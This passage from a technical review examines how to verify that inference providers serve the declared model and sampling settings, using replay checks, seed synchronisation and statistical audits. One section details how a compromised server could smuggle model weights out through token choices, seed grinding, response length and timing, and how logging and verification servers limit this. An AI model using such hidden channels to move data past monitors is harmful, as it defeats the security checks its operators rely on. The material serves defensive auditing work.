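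The averages also explain why some faults need larger batches. With 4-bit weights, Llama's margins averaged 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Over 300 tokens, the standard error of the average is 0.21/√300, or 0.012, so the average lies about three standard errors above zero. With the FP8 cache, the average was about 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.08, so the average lies roughly two standard errors above zero over 300 tokens and nearly seven over 3,000.

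These estimates fit the measured results. On the two 8B models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and detecting the FP8 cache typically took 1,000 to 5,000. No fault needed more than a few thousand. Faults were harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The next table gives the AUC for that model, measured against a pool of honest vLLM runs on different GPUs. The AUC is the probability that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's version counts only thresholds that would flag at most 1 percent of honest batches.

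| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper claims that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That is the ordinary AUC, which covers all thresholds, so a verifier who can tolerate few false alarms should plan for about 1,000 tokens. Each batch was also a random sample of tokens from many responses. If rounding errors cluster within a response, as seems likely, a single response of 300 tokens would give weaker evidence than the table implies.

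### Setting the threshold

The verifier needs honest runs to learn how large the average margin can get from rounding alone. Karvonen and colleagues split their data in half, fitted a simple classifier on one half and tested it on the other. They tried several percentiles of the honest margins as the clipping maximum. The 99.9th generally worked well for quantization and the 99.999th for rare bugs, and a good choice could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. They had examples of each fault to tune on, but a real verifier doesn't know which fault to expect, so they recommend running several detectors side by side.

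The choice of which runs count as honest matters more. When the verifier used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and engine as the provider, Qwen3-30B-A3B matched on about 99.9 percent of tokens, and a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault, including T = 1.1. When the honest vLLM runs were pooled across GPU types and multi-GPU setups, the check could no longer detect T = 1.1 or the bug that picked between the top two tokens, because these faults cause margins no larger than a change of GPU does.

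Hugging Face's library differed even more from the reference. Its average margin on this model was 0.06, against 0.05 for the 4-bit weights under vLLM, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their default pool. When they included it, the FP8 cache also became hard to detect, though 4-bit weights and a wrong seed could still be detected. They don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or the software causes the difference. An honest provider running this model on Hugging Face's library would risk failing a check calibrated on vLLM alone. They leave it to the user to decide how much of this variation to accept, which is reasonable, but the provider needs to know that limit in advance.

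The same problem arises with precision. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tests Token-DiFR against an attack that hides malicious behaviour in a model's weights so that it appears only after quantization. With a full-precision reference, the check also flagged harmless 4-bit versions of all three small models tested. With an honest 4-bit run as the baseline, it flagged every malicious model and no harmless one. A verifier should therefore use 4-bit runs to set the threshold for a provider that openly serves 4-bit weights.

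Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler calibration for everyday use. The verifier keeps one reference setup, deliberately introduces a small fault such as the FP8 cache, and accepts any provider that diverges less than the faulty setup does. This avoids collecting runs from every possible machine, but the verifier can't detect anything that causes less divergence than the chosen fault.

Matching the provider's setup exactly gives the tightest threshold, but a verifier that runs the same sampling code on the same hardware may reproduce the provider's bugs and see a perfect match. Anthropic's faulty top-k operation could have passed such a check whenever the replay triggered the same error. To find that kind of bug, the verifier should write its own sampling code, even if it copies everything else.

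### Why not just check how likely the text is?

A simpler score, cross-entropy, needs no seed. The verifier takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability under the trusted model and averages over the batch. This average rises when a provider serves a worse model, because the resulting text is less likely under the trusted model. Llama's honest runs averaged 0.50 or 0.51, and the run with 4-bit weights averaged 0.56.

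A provider can undo that rise by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose likelier tokens. At a temperature of 0.89, the same 4-bit model averaged 0.46, below the figure for an honest provider. Detectors that look for unusually high values then did little better than chance. A detector that also flagged low values would catch this setting, but the provider could tune the temperature more finely. Token-DiFR still detected the cheating. Its average margin rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05, because the wrong temperature added more mismatches.

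Cross-entropy also depends on what the text is about. A list of consecutive numbers scores much lower than a list of random ones, even when the provider sampled both correctly. Cross-entropy also ignores the seed, so it gives no evidence about whether the provider used the agreed random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues found that cross-entropy needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect some faults, such as quantization.

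Cross-entropy nevertheless did better on Qwen3-30B-A3B with pooled hardware, where it detected both T = 1.1 and the top-2 bug while the average margin detected neither. The paper's tables suggest why. Every honest run of this model had a cross-entropy of 0.27, on every GPU and engine, while the run at T = 1.1 had 0.29. The honest average margins ranged from 0.00 to 0.06, which hid the small effect of the higher temperature.

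Token-DiFR can make up some of this loss by averaging the margins differently. One variant sets every margin below the 99.99th percentile to zero, and it detected the top-2 bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe no such result for the temperature change, so a verifier who can't match the provider's hardware should also compute the cross-entropy, which takes almost no extra computation once the logits are available.

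### What a replay needs, and what a failed one means

The verifier needs the weights, so outsiders can replay outputs only from open models. A company with a closed model can check its own traffic or let an auditor do it. The verifier also needs the seed, except at temperature 0, where there is no sampling noise. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Karvonen and colleagues stress that once seeds are synchronised, anyone with the weights can check any logged request later. A provider that stores the prompt, tokens and seed could therefore investigate a complaint weeks afterwards.

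In practice, seeds are the main obstacle. The *token-difr* package works only at temperature 0 because providers haven't standardised seeds. According to its page, a typical audit of 100 prompts with 200 tokens each costs under two cents. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for most purposes, which would cost a few cents at their estimate of a few dollars per million tokens.

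A batch of that size gives little evidence about any single response. In Llama's honest runs, about 4 tokens in 10,000 fell outside the verifier's cut-offs. If these were spread evenly, an honest response of 500 tokens would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one, so one forbidden token doesn't prove cheating. Audits can also miss rare tampering. If a provider alters 1 response in 1,000, an audit of 20 random responses has a 2 percent chance of including an altered one, and averaging over the batch would dilute its effect. Spot checks work well for faults that affect all of a provider's traffic but are poor at finding interference with a few chosen requests.

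Karvonen and colleagues did not test constrained decoding, where the verifier would also have to apply the token mask before finding the winning token.

They didn't test speculative decoding because vLLM 0.10 didn't support it natively, but they sketch a method for verifying it. The provider records whether each token was an accepted draft token, a replacement for a rejected one, or the extra token added when the whole draft is accepted. The verifier then runs the draft and target models over the text and computes how likely each token was, given its recorded type and the seed.

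The gap matters more now that vLLM can change how many draft tokens it checks at each step, a feature described in *Adaptive Verification in vLLM* (vLLM, 2026). The finished text doesn't show these counts, so a verifier would need a record of them. *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (2026) removes part of this difficulty by deriving the random numbers from the request's seed and the token's position, so a second GPU can reproduce the random numbers however the engine schedules its drafts.

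Speculative decoding also changes the rounding. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), the large model checked four draft tokens at a time at 16-bit precision. Across 5,253 positions, the rounding noise had a 99th percentile of 0.375 and a maximum of 1.375. The noise changed some tokens even under greedy decoding, so an honest provider that uses speculative decoding may need a separate threshold.

### An independent replay, and one seed for many requests

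Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, replayed vLLM outputs to find out why models degrade when developers train them repeatedly on their own text. They suspected that the random numbers were the cause. They took 24 responses from each of two small models, StableLM-2-1.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B, rebuilt vLLM's noise from the seed and ran the models in Hugging Face's library.

The first replay recovered 90 and 87 percent of the tokens from the two models. Some responses went off track because the replay picked a shorter token that began the same word, and the text alone couldn't show which token the model had used. When Liu and Han let the software step back once in each of those responses, it recovered 98 percent for both models. With the wrong seed, it recovered only 24 and 20 percent. That is far below the 76 to 85 percent that Karvonen and colleagues found, because these models were much less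 certain of the next word. About two thirds of the tokens were not the most probable choice, and the right seed recovered at least 97 percent of those, against 4 percent for the wrong one. The replay is a good independent confirmation that a known seed nearly determines the text, though only 3 of the 24 responses from each model matched in full. Liu and Han did not test it on a cheating provider.

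They also found that if a client sends many prompts to vLLM with one seed, every request gets the same noise at the same position. In StableLM-2-1.6B's responses, the word "in" appeared at position 14 in 262 of 800 texts, when about 5 would be normal. Each response is still a fair sample on its own, but together they give an auditor less independent evidence than their token count suggests. Karvonen and colleagues' runs also used a fixed seed. If every request received it, as would happen with vLLM's batch interface, their 2,000 responses shared at most 512 sets of noise. An auditor should give each request its own seed.

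### Removing the noise instead of tolerating it

A verifier that can reproduce the provider's logits exactly needs no margin, batch or threshold. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that does this by fixing the hardware and software. Two H100 servers processed 1,000 prompts, and hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. An A100 gave logits that differed by about one part in ten million, so EigenAI plans a separate group of verifiers for each type of GPU.

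Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, emulates the GPU's rounding in software, so the verifier doesn't need matching hardware. Some of the chips' built-in functions deviate slightly from the standard rounding rules, but always in the same way, so Cankaya stores one such function's results for every possible input in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator also adds numbers in the same order as the GPU's own routines. The provider doesn't have to slow down its servers, but the verifier needs to know which routines ran and what else was in the batch. If the provider supplies those records, the verifier can again treat a single wrong token as evidence of a deviation.

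## How much hidden choice a replay check still allows

Few verifiers can reproduce a provider's logits exactly, so a replay check usually has to accept more than one token wherever rounding could have changed which token was sampled. At each of these positions, a dishonest provider can choose whichever accepted token it prefers and still pass. This leaves the provider a small amount of hidden choice, which a verifier can measure in bits.

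### The admissible set

The admissible set at a position is the set of tokens the verifier would accept there, given the prompt, the text so far, the seed and an allowance for numerical noise. The provider can pick any token in the set, so a set of n tokens allows log₂ n bits of free choice. A set of one token allows none, and a set of two allows one bit. The total for a response is the sum over all its positions.

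The number of tokens a verifier accepts depends on how much noise it tolerates. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, token b won, token a had a margin of 0.19, d had 1.60 and c had 2.00. A verifier that accepts margins up to 0.1 accepts only b. If it accepts margins up to 0.25, it also accepts a, which gives the provider one bit of hidden choice. At 1.8 it accepts a, b and d, which gives 1.58 bits.

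In experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2 percent of tokens were branching points, where noise made more than one next token possible. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens has two admissible tokens at 2 percent of its positions and one everywhere else. The provider then has one bit of choice at each of 20 positions, or 20 bits in total, so about a million different responses (2²⁰) would pass. With no check, a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would allow 17 bits at every position, or 17,000 bits in total.

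The share of points where responses fork depends heavily on the servers. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the responses in a tree that forks wherever two of them continue differently. About 5 percent of the points in the tree were forks, compared with only 0.2 percent when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own vLLM server. At one bit per fork, a 1,000-token response would leave about 50 bits of hidden choice at the first rate and 2 bits at the second.

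The 20 bits give a provider limited power to steer an answer, because it can choose only between nearly tied tokens, and only where such ties happen to occur. In Sun and Zhang's brand experiment, the deciding token came about six tokens into the response. If 2 percent of positions have a near-tie, the chance of at least one in the first six is 11 percent. The provider has more choice over later tokens, since changing one token can change the rest of the text. By token 150, a response has had three near-ties on average, which gives the provider about eight versions to choose from. If those were independent samples, the provider could raise the probability of an outcome from 5 percent to 34 percent. They are probably more alike than that, because they share a seed and much of their text.

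### Smuggling data out in token choices

Someone can use all 20 bits to hide data in a response, because any free choice can carry a bit. Rinberg and colleagues designed their scheme against an attacker who has taken over the model's server and wants to send the model's weights to an accomplice posing as a customer.

Weights are very large, so a company can slow this theft by capping how much data leaves its data centre, as Ryan Greenblatt proposed in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). But the cap can't be lower than the amount of text that customers must receive. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, put this at very roughly 1 terabyte a day for OpenAI, which is comparable to the size of a large model's weights. The responses themselves therefore need a check:

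1. An API server, which handles all traffic to and from the model, writes each prompt, response and seed to a log that nobody can alter afterwards.
2. A separate verification server replays a random sample of the log on a trusted copy of the model.
3. It scores each token, and a security team investigates large discrepancies.

Karvonen and colleagues treat a replay as a hypothesis test, in which the verifier decides whether harmless noise alone explains the mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues ask how much information an attacker could send without failing the check. They model the theft of a model's weights as a game in which the attacker receives a random string, which stands in for the weights, and must encode it in a response. The attacker wins if the verifier doesn't flag the response and an accomplice recovers the string exactly from it. The accomplice may know the model's probabilities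 and the seed. If only N responses to a given prompt and seed would pass the check, one response can carry at most log₂ N bits, whatever code the attacker uses.

To decide whether a token passes, the verifier estimates the probability that an honest server with this seed would have produced it under ordinary rounding noise. For the inverse probability transform, the verifier again measures how much of a normal distribution around u falls inside the token's interval. For Gumbel-max, it assumes that every logit could be off by a random error and estimates the chance that the token would still come first. The token must also survive the cut-offs.

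The Gumbel-max score has a flaw. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens got the worst possible score, tied with a large number of very unlikely tokens. If the verifier accepted that score, it would have to admit all of them. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second test, the token's rank among the raw logits, and sorted tokens into three classes:

| Class | Likelihood score | Rank by raw logit | Bits counted at that position |
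|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At or above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the size of the admissible set |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Within the top R | log₂ R |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Outside the top R | log₂ of the vocabulary size |

In their main results R is 8, so a suspicious token counts for 3 bits instead of about 17.

### Where the 200-fold slowdown comes from

Rinberg and colleagues tested the Gumbel-max score on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 500 prompts from a collection of real chats, using up to 500 tokens per answer, at temperature 1, top-k 50 and top-p 0.95. They used these honest runs to measure how much hidden data each threshold would let through and how many honest tokens it would flag. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the data an attacker could send to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum,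 while classing fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous. The results were slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

Cutting an attacker's data rate to less than 0.5 percent of its original value makes stealing a model's weights take more than 200 times as long. Suppose the service writes 1 terabyte of text a day, at about 4 bytes per token. That is 250 billion tokens, which could carry 531 gigabytes at 17 bits each, so an attacker could steal 1 terabyte of weights in about two days. At 0.5 percent of that rate, or 0.085 bits per token, the attacker gets 2.7 gigabytes a day and needs more than a year.

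The false-positive rate is low per token, but false alarms could still affect many responses. If they were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 percent would mean that 9.5 percent of honest 1,000-token responses contained at least one token wrongly flagged as dangerous. A company that blocked all of these responses would annoy many customers.

The comparison with 17 bits also overstates the scheme's benefit. A response that used all 17 bits would be gibberish, and a simple filter for improbable text would catch it. These runs used a top-k of 50, so a token within the cut-offs can carry at most log₂ 50, or 5.6, bits. Against an attacker who stays within them, a cut to 0.085 bits is about 66-fold. The gain is smaller still if the text must also look natural, because the attacker is then limited by the unpredictability of the model's own writing, and the model usually favours a few of those 50 tokens.

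The replay should help more where the model has many plausible next tokens, because the seed still determines most of the choices. When Rinberg and colleagues announced their paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked what would happen if the prompt called for random numbers. An author replied that they had given Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for one more, at temperature 0. Ten runs produced only two different answers. However, near-ties are more common in unpredictable text. Kezins (August 2026) reported in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* that prompts which raise output entropy widen the admissible set and cut the slowdown to between 60 and 118 times, depending on the model.

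### What has to hold for the bound to apply

The most important assumption is that the randomness can be trusted. If the attacker can set each token's random number, it can encode data in what looks like ordinary sampling, and every token will match the replay. With a top-k of 50, the capacity of a 1,000-token response could rise from 85 bits to as much as 5,600, though natural-looking text would hold less. If one seed fixes the whole response, the attacker can still try many seeds and keep a useful one. A million tries could encode up to 20 bits, as much as the numerical noise allowed in the earlier example. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted generator that ties the seed to the request, a temperature and cut-offs that stay fixed for the session, and a limit on restarts.

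The paper's threat model lets the accomplice choose the seed, but its list of assumptions rules this out. The accomplice doesn't have the weights, so it can't leak them through its choice of seed. At most, it can look for seeds that produce more branching points. The case to prevent is the compromised server choosing the seed, because that choice can carry data.

Rinberg and colleagues also derive tighter limits for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed and so can't tell which tokens were free choices. Their formula for the strictest design appears to contain an error. With two admissible tokens at 2 percent of positions, it gives 0.86 bits per token, far above the limit of 0.02 from simple counting. The formula seems to assume that a token forced by the seed always carries the wrong bit, but it would carry the right one half the time by chance. Correcting this gives a limit of about 0.0003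 bits per token.

A replay check limits an attacker only if the log is complete and accurate. Attackers can avoid the check by sending a response without logging it, or by logging what the model would have written and sending something else. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the records in a hash tree, which exposes later changes, and refusing to release any output that doesn't match a logged input. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a log that doesn't depend on the company's own servers. Network taps on every cable leaving the data centre would hash all the traffic, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash.

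If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, replaying 460 randomly chosen messages gives a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and replaying 12,460 gives the same chance of including at least 100. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one GPU could do the checking for about 200,000 GPUs that serve customers. But if the attacker knows which messages the verifier will replay, it can hide the data in the others, and extra checks won't help.

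The check depends on an honest verification server, because an attacker who also controls that server can make it approve everything. Rinberg and colleagues point out that this server is easier to protect because it doesn't need to be fast. It can run simple code on isolated machines, and several teams can each run their own. It should send out only its verdicts, because any other output could be used to leak the weights.

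The replay covers only the tokens, so it can miss data sent through side channels. An attacker could encode data in the delays between tokens, which no later check of the text would reveal. The length of the response can also carry data if the sampling rule doesn't fix where a response ends. Choosing among 1,000 possible lengths could encode up to 10 bits, half of what noise allowed in the earlier example. Rinberg and colleagues recommend sending responses at a steady pace and padding their length. Cankaya's group would put a gateway device on the network connection to erase timing signals and any data hidden in network headers.

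The calculation treats the weights as a random string, which can't be compressed, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker can compress them by a factor of 16 or more. The slowdown is still 200-fold, because compression speeds up both cases equally, but the year of protection shrinks to about three and a half weeks.

### Reducing the leftover choice

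The most direct way to limit hidden choice is to reduce the noise, for instance by running the check on the same hardware and software as the provider. Some forms of speculative decoding increase hidden choice because they accept any draft token that is likely enough, which allows more tokens at each position.

Rinberg and colleagues also suggest that when several tokens are nearly tied, the server should choose among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This seems only to move the problem to a different gap between scores. Suppose the server picks token a over token b whenever their scores are within 0.2. Noise no longer matters when the scores are exactly tied, but it matters just as much when b leads by 0.2, because a tiny error then decides whether the rule applies.

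On LessWrong, a commenter asked whether it would be simpler to remove the nondeterminism by replacing faulty hardware or patching faulty software. One reply was that the variation is normal and hard to remove, especially if the verifier uses different hardware. A co-author added that even perfectly repeatable inference would still need the trusted log and the verification server, and that determinism would only reduce the number of samples needed for a given level of confidence. The log and server would still be needed, but determinism would do more than reduce the sample count. With exact arithmetic, every admissible set has one member, so the leftover capacity from noise falls to zero, as the original post acknowledges. Exact arithmetic would not stop a server from grinding for seeds, however.

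A company that can't remove the noise could limit its effect by having the verifier add up the bits for each response and hold back any response that exceeds a cap. If branching points were independent, the 1,000-token response in the earlier example would average 20 bits with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a cap of 40 bits would almost never stop an honest response. In practice, unpredictable text has more branching points, so a fixed cap would hold back creative writing more often than code. Kezins recommends adjusting the verifier's tolerance to the entropy at each position. Rinberg and colleagues suggest regenerating responses that fail. The regeneration should reuse the same seed, because a new seed would give the attacker another draw.

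*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) applies the same idea to agreements that limit what a data centre may compute. The verifier would control a device that all traffic passes through, and could demand proof that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of undeclared work.

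A verifier can also count how often the provider chose the alternative token. An attacker who hides random bits at 20 branching points will differ from the verifier's choice at about 10 of them. An honest server differs only where rounding changes the selected token, which should happen less often. A large enough batch of responses would therefore probably expose an attacker who used the full allowance, which is one reason to expect real theft to be slower than the bound permits. Counting offers less protection against a provider that alters a few selected responses.

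Staff can't review every flagged token. At 250 billion tokens a day, a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent produces 25 million false alarms, or 2,500 if the verifier samples one message in 10,000. Rinberg and colleagues advise pooling the scores first, by user, by machine or over time. They say no single way of pooling is right, because an attacker could spread the data across many accounts or concentrate it on one GPU. They suggest lowering the output limit for a suspicious account or isolating a suspicious machine while staff investigate. Staff can also ask the customer, who may have an innocent reason for unusual text. To protect privacy, the system can count alarms under pseudonyms that change regularly and start a closer review only when the count for one pseudonym passes a set limit.

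## Testing outputs when the seed is not available

Most hosted services don't give the client a seed it can replay, so the client can test only the text. It can send the same request many times and compare how often each answer appears with how often it should appear under the declared settings. This works best for open models, because the client can run the weights and compute the expected frequencies.

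### Estimating the temperature

Dividing one token's softmax probability by another's cancels the sum that they share, which leaves

ln(pₐ / p_b) = (zₐ − z_b) / T

A client can therefore repeat a question that has a one-token answer, count how often each token comes back, and solve for T. Suppose the logit gap between tokens a and b is 0.51, and 10,000 requests return a 6,139 times and b 3,861 times. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these counts is 0.464, so the estimate of T is 0.51/0.464, or about 1.10. Sampling noise typically shifts this estimate by about 0.05.

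To tell T = 1 from T = 1.1 reliably, the client needs about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

draws, where p₀ and p₁ are the likelier token's shares at the two temperatures. The constants 1.645 and 1.282 correspond to a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest provider and a 10 percent chance of missing the change. With a gap of 0.51, the shares are 62.5 and 61.4 percent. The top of the fraction is 1.42 and the bottom is 0.0109, so n is about 17,000.

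| Logit gap | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 1.1 | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 62.5% | 61.4% | 17,000 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 89.9% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 93.9% | 2,200 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 8,600 |

Temperature barely changes the shares of two tokens that are nearly tied, and if the gap between their logits is very large, the less likely token appears too seldom to measure. The best gap is about 2.4, and the client can search for a question with a gap near that by running the open model on its own machine. Halving the difference in temperature roughly quadruples the number of draws needed to detect it.

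The client can also use a question with several possible answers to distinguish a changed temperature from a logit bias. If the client plots each answer's log-odds against its logit gap from a reference answer, the points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope 1/T. A bias on one token moves that token's point off the line and leaves the others in place. A bias is easier to detect than a small temperature change. At T = 1, a bias of 1 raises a token's probability from 5 percent to 12.5 percent, which the client can detect in about 110 draws if it knows which token to watch.

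For a closed model, the client doesn't know the logit gap between two tokens, but it can still check whether the service responds to the temperature setting. The log-odds between the tokens at a requested temperature of 0.5 should be twice those at 1. This wouldn't reveal a provider that multiplied every requested temperature by 1.1, because the ratio would stay the same.

These calculations assume independent draws, so the client should not send a fixed seed. A service that reuses cached answers will also make the results look more certain than they are.

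### Finding cut-offs from tokens that never appear

Temperature never removes a token, so if a reasonably likely token never appears, the provider has probably applied a cut-off or a mask. A token with probability q is absent from all of n honest draws with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent after about 3/q draws. In the four-token toy vocabulary, the last token has a 1.9 percent chance at T = 1, so about 155 draws without it are good evidence that something removed it. The client can also watch for any of the tokens that a cut-off would remove. This takes about 300 draws if their combined probability is 1 percent, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

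The tokens that appear put bounds on top-p. If the first three tokens of the toy vocabulary appear and the fourth doesn't, top-p lies between 0.84 and 0.98, because the first two tokens reach 0.839 and the first three reach 0.981. One question usually gives a wide range. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) narrows it by using questions with 10 to 40 possible answers, such as a random month or a random date in March, and averaging the estimates from two of them. If all 31 dates were equally likely, each would add about 3 percentage points to the running total, and 196 honest draws would have at least a 95 percent chance of including every date. Real models give some answers more often than others, so the client needs the model's own probabilities and usually more draws.

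Telling top-k from top-p takes at least two questions, because either could have removed the same tokens on a single question. If the second question has a flatter distribution, top-k keeps the same number of tokens as before, while top-p keeps more. A mask can leave a different pattern, removing a likely token while less likely ones still appear. Anthropic's top-k bug would have shown up this way if the client had happened to ask during one of the affected batches.

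### Comparing whole responses

A client who doesn't know what the provider might have changed needs a more general test. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the client collects responses to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test uses the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of responses within each set with the similarity between the sets:

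MMD = average k(P, P′) + average k(Q, Q′) − 2 × average k(P, Q)

P and P′ are two responses from the trusted model, Q and Q′ are two from the service, and k is a similarity score called a kernel. Gao and colleagues use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two responses have the same token. To see how large the result can get by chance, the client repeatedly draws both sets from the trusted model, or pools the two real sets and splits them at random, and recomputes the result each time.

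With this kernel, the test in effect compares how often each token appears at each position. This makes it efficient, but it misses differences only in how tokens are combined across positions. Suppose one model writes "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time, while another writes "ab" and "ba" equally often. Each letter appears half the time at each position for both models, so the MMD is zero even though they never write the same string. A kernel based on exact matches between responses would detect the difference, but long responses almost never repeat in a small sample.

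Gao and colleagues ran the test on five models with 25 prompts, 50-token answers, T = 1 and an average of 10 responses per prompt. The changes they tried to detect included three lower numerical precisions and a watermark that added 2.5 to the logits of preferred tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4 percent, but power was much lower against 16-bit precision. A service that passes may therefore still have changed something.

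In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11. The test accepted both full-precision and 16-bit weights as honest. Perplexity failed on every model and prompt set. In one example, the trusted Llama-3 8B continued a book reference with different publishers and dates, while all three of Perplexity's continuations gave St. Martin's Press, 1988. They conclude that Perplexity's distribution seemed to have lower entropy (less variety). A lower temperature or tighter top-p would have this effect, but so could other changes, and the test doesn't identify the cause. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues state that no provider saw the results before publication.

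The client must send each prompt several times for this test, a pattern that a dishonest provider could recognise and answer honestly. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once:

1. Pick 100 ordinary prompts, for example from real chats.
2. Get one response to each from the service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model.
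3. Score each response by its average log-rank. A token's rank is its place when the trusted model sorts the vocabulary by probability, so the most likely token has rank 1 and a log-rank of 0.
4. For each prompt, find the share of the trusted responses that score lower than the service's response, and break ties at random.
5. Test whether these 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the Cramér–von Mises test, which measures the distance between the observed and expected distributions.

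If the service is honest, its response is equally likely to rank anywhere among the trusted responses by score. If the provider secretly lowers the temperature, its responses contain more top-ranked tokens and so score lower, and the share of trusted responses scoring below each one tends to be near 0.

Zhu and colleagues report that this test detected changes in temperature and top-p better than the MMD test on two models, with T = 0.5 and no top-p cut-off as the baseline. Their theoretical analysis suggests why small changes take many prompts to detect. If a change shifts the tokens' probabilities by a small amount ε but keeps their ranking the same, as a temperature change does, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to 1/ε².

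They also measured power when a provider replaced only a fraction of responses with those of another model, and averaged it over all fractions from 0 to 1. For 4-bit versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the averages were 0.64, 0.59 and 0.39, compared with 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21 for the MMD test. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. They ran the MMD test on only 100 responses of up to 30 tokens, less data than the 250 responses of 50 tokens that Gao and colleagues used, so the comparison may underestimate its power.

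Harmless differences can also cause failures. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each response. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service 21 percent of the time. A local copy on a different type of GPU failed the MMD test in 8 to 14 percent of trials and the rank test in 6 to 9 percent, although both tests were designed for a 5 percent false positive rate. Zhu and colleagues have not tried the rank test against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

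Later work has adapted these tests to AI agents, which choose among software tools. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a service picks each tool for a set of prompt templates. Its kernel is 1 if two samples have the same template and tool choice, and 0 otherwise, so the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of frequencies. With enough samples, this detects any difference in tool choice. An auditor can also update the evidence after each response and stop as soon as it is strong enough. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) does this to catch providers that bill for too many tokens.

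### Using returned log-probabilities

Some services return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23 percent of the endpoints it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did this. Its test sends the single letter "x" 10 times on each of two dates, asking for one token each time. It averages each token's log-probability for each date, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Randomly reassigning the samples to the two dates shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

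This test reached an AUC of 0.915 on 290 slightly altered copies of five open models, compared with 0.670 for the MMD test. At GPT-4.1's prices, running this test every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, and running the MMD test would cost $146. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found several likely changes, including nine across Fireworks's 14 endpoints.

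These results concern the forward pass. Chauvin and colleagues define log-probabilities at T = 1, before sampling, so a provider could change the temperature, add a bias afterwards or choose the random numbers without affecting them. But the client can compare the log-probabilities with the text. At T = 1, a token that the service reports at 5 percent should be chosen about 5 percent of the time. If the reported log-probabilities are accurate, the client can also use them to get the logit gaps for the temperature estimate without knowing the weights. A dishonest provider could report numbers that match its altered sampling, and with a closed model the client would have nothing else to check them against.

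### Checking at temperature zero

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a client with an open model can replay a greedy response without a seed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in November 2025 on five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each service 2,000 prompts and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each on a 16-bit reference model. For comparison, they replayed the outputs of four local copies: one at 16 bits, one at 8 bits, one with an 8-bit cache and one at 4 bits.

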